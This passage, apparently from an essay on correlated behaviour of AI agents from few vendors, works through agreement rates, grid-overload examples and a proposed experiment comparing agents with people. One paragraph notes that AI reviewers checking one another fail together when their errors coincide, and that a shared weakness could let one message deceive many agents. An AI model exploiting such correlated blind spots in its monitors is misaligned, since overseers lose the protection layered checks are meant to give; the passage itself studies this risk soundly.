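Using models from more vendors makes AI systems much less likely to act alike if the models choose independently and are equally likely to pick each option. It helps much less if the models favor the same option, and not at all if they share a default. If all the systems use one vendor's models, it doesn't matter how similar those models are to other companies' models.

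The agreement rate separates the two influences more neatly. Let H be the probability that two randomly chosen agents come from the same vendor, which is the sum of the squared market shares. Then

agreement rate = H × (agreement within vendors) + (1 − H) × (agreement between vendors)

Here H is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. With the rates that Ballestero and colleagues found when models simply picked an answer, two agents would agree 0.30 × 58% + 0.70 × 36% = 43% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. Even if each agent knew it should differ from the others, the rate would be about 14%, compared with 4% for people. Splitting the market equally among ten vendors would lower the 43% only to 38%. Keeping the four vendors but making their models as different from each other as people are would lower it to 27%. On these numbers, similarity between vendors' models raises agreement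 more than market concentration does.

The example's weakest assumption is that one vendor's agents all choose alike. Vendors sell several models at once, and Anthropic says each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to character training. Owners' instructions vary too. Suppose instructions determine the choice for 40% of owners, who split evenly between charging and waiting. Even if all vendors share one default, only 80% of agents then act alike, made up of the 60% that follow the default and the 20% whose instructions match it. With the same even split, reaching 90% requires that instructions determine the choice for no more than 20% of owners.

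### When similar actions do harm

Identical choices do little harm if each affects only whoever made it. If thousands of charities all repair their roofs, builders may be busy, but one charity's repair doesn't make another's worse. In a market, though, correlated orders don't average out. Ross and colleagues measured this for trading decisions and leave open whether it happens in other fields.

Similarity can even reduce the chance of failure if a system's capacity is low enough. Suppose the grid overloads when more than 75% of the batteries charge at once. If the four vendors choose independently and with even odds, this happens in 3 of the 16 outcomes, or 19% of the time. If they share a default that is equally likely to be either choice, it happens 50% of the time. But if the grid can handle only 35% of the batteries at once, independent vendors overload it in 11 of the 16 outcomes, or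 69% of the time, while the shared default still overloads it 50% of the time.

The difference arises because independent choices tend to produce a total near the average, which is safe only if the system's limit is higher. Similar choices make very high and very low totals more likely. They are therefore most dangerous in systems designed on the assumption that users' choices will partly cancel out, as many banks, roads and power grids probably are.

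Similarity also weakens safeguards in which one AI system checks another. Dung and Mai argue that layering several AI safety methods helps only to the extent that the methods don't fail together. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad decisions, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same ones.

In other cases, people want AI systems to act alike. Delivery robots that meet in a corridor should all keep to the same side. If a new kind of fraud reaches a million agents, all of them should refuse, though a shared weakness would let the same message deceive them all. In the simulated markets, similar traders did harm only when they all read the same misleading comments. Variety helps protect against shared mistakes, but it can lead some agents to do worse when the common response is right.

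### A test that would decide the question

No published study has tested deployed agents from many vendors and comparable people on the same new events. A decisive experiment would start with about 100 invented situations, written after the models' training ended and kept private. A panel of specialists would confirm that each situation has at least two defensible responses and that no well-known rule settles the choice. Each situation would also have a familiar counterpart, such as an ordinary price warning to match an unprecedented one.

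Testing many situations matters more than running each one many times. If four vendors choose evenly and independently between two options, all four will agree in about one situation out of eight by chance, so a single case of agreement, however striking, proves little. Over 100 situations, chance would produce about 12 or 13 such cases, give or take about three, and 30 would be hard to attribute to chance.

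Four groups would face each situation:

- bare models from as many vendors as possible, with one short instruction
- the same models as working agents, with the tools, memory and instructions of real users
- many copies of one vendor's agent, again with real users' instructions
- people who do the job in question, each answering once, with the same information and time limit

The researchers would record what each participant was doing beforehand, what it did afterward and how long it took. They could then distinguish a shared default from a shared change in behavior, and both from the speed of the response. They would also give half of the participants an identically worded message and the other half reports from different sources, to find out how much of the agreement comes from the message rather than the models.

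The main result would be the gap between how often different vendors' agents agree and how often people do, compared across novel and familiar situations. If the gap is as wide in novel situations, the premise of shared defaults still stands. If it closes, the danger mostly comes from many copies of one model. If the bare models agree but the working agents don't, users' instructions, tools and memories already provide much of the variety that the models lack.

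As a final step, researchers would feed the recorded choices into a simulation of the relevant market, grid or road network, since whether a given rate of agreement is harmful depends on the system. They would have to replace the situations regularly, because published ones soon end up in training data.

Outside researchers would struggle to get access to agents in actual use, with real users' instructions, but a regulator could ask companies to test them. According to Reed and colleagues, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests for the financial sector by the end of 2026. A test that gave every bank's agents the same invented event on the same morning could directly measure how much they agree, unlike separate tests of each bank.
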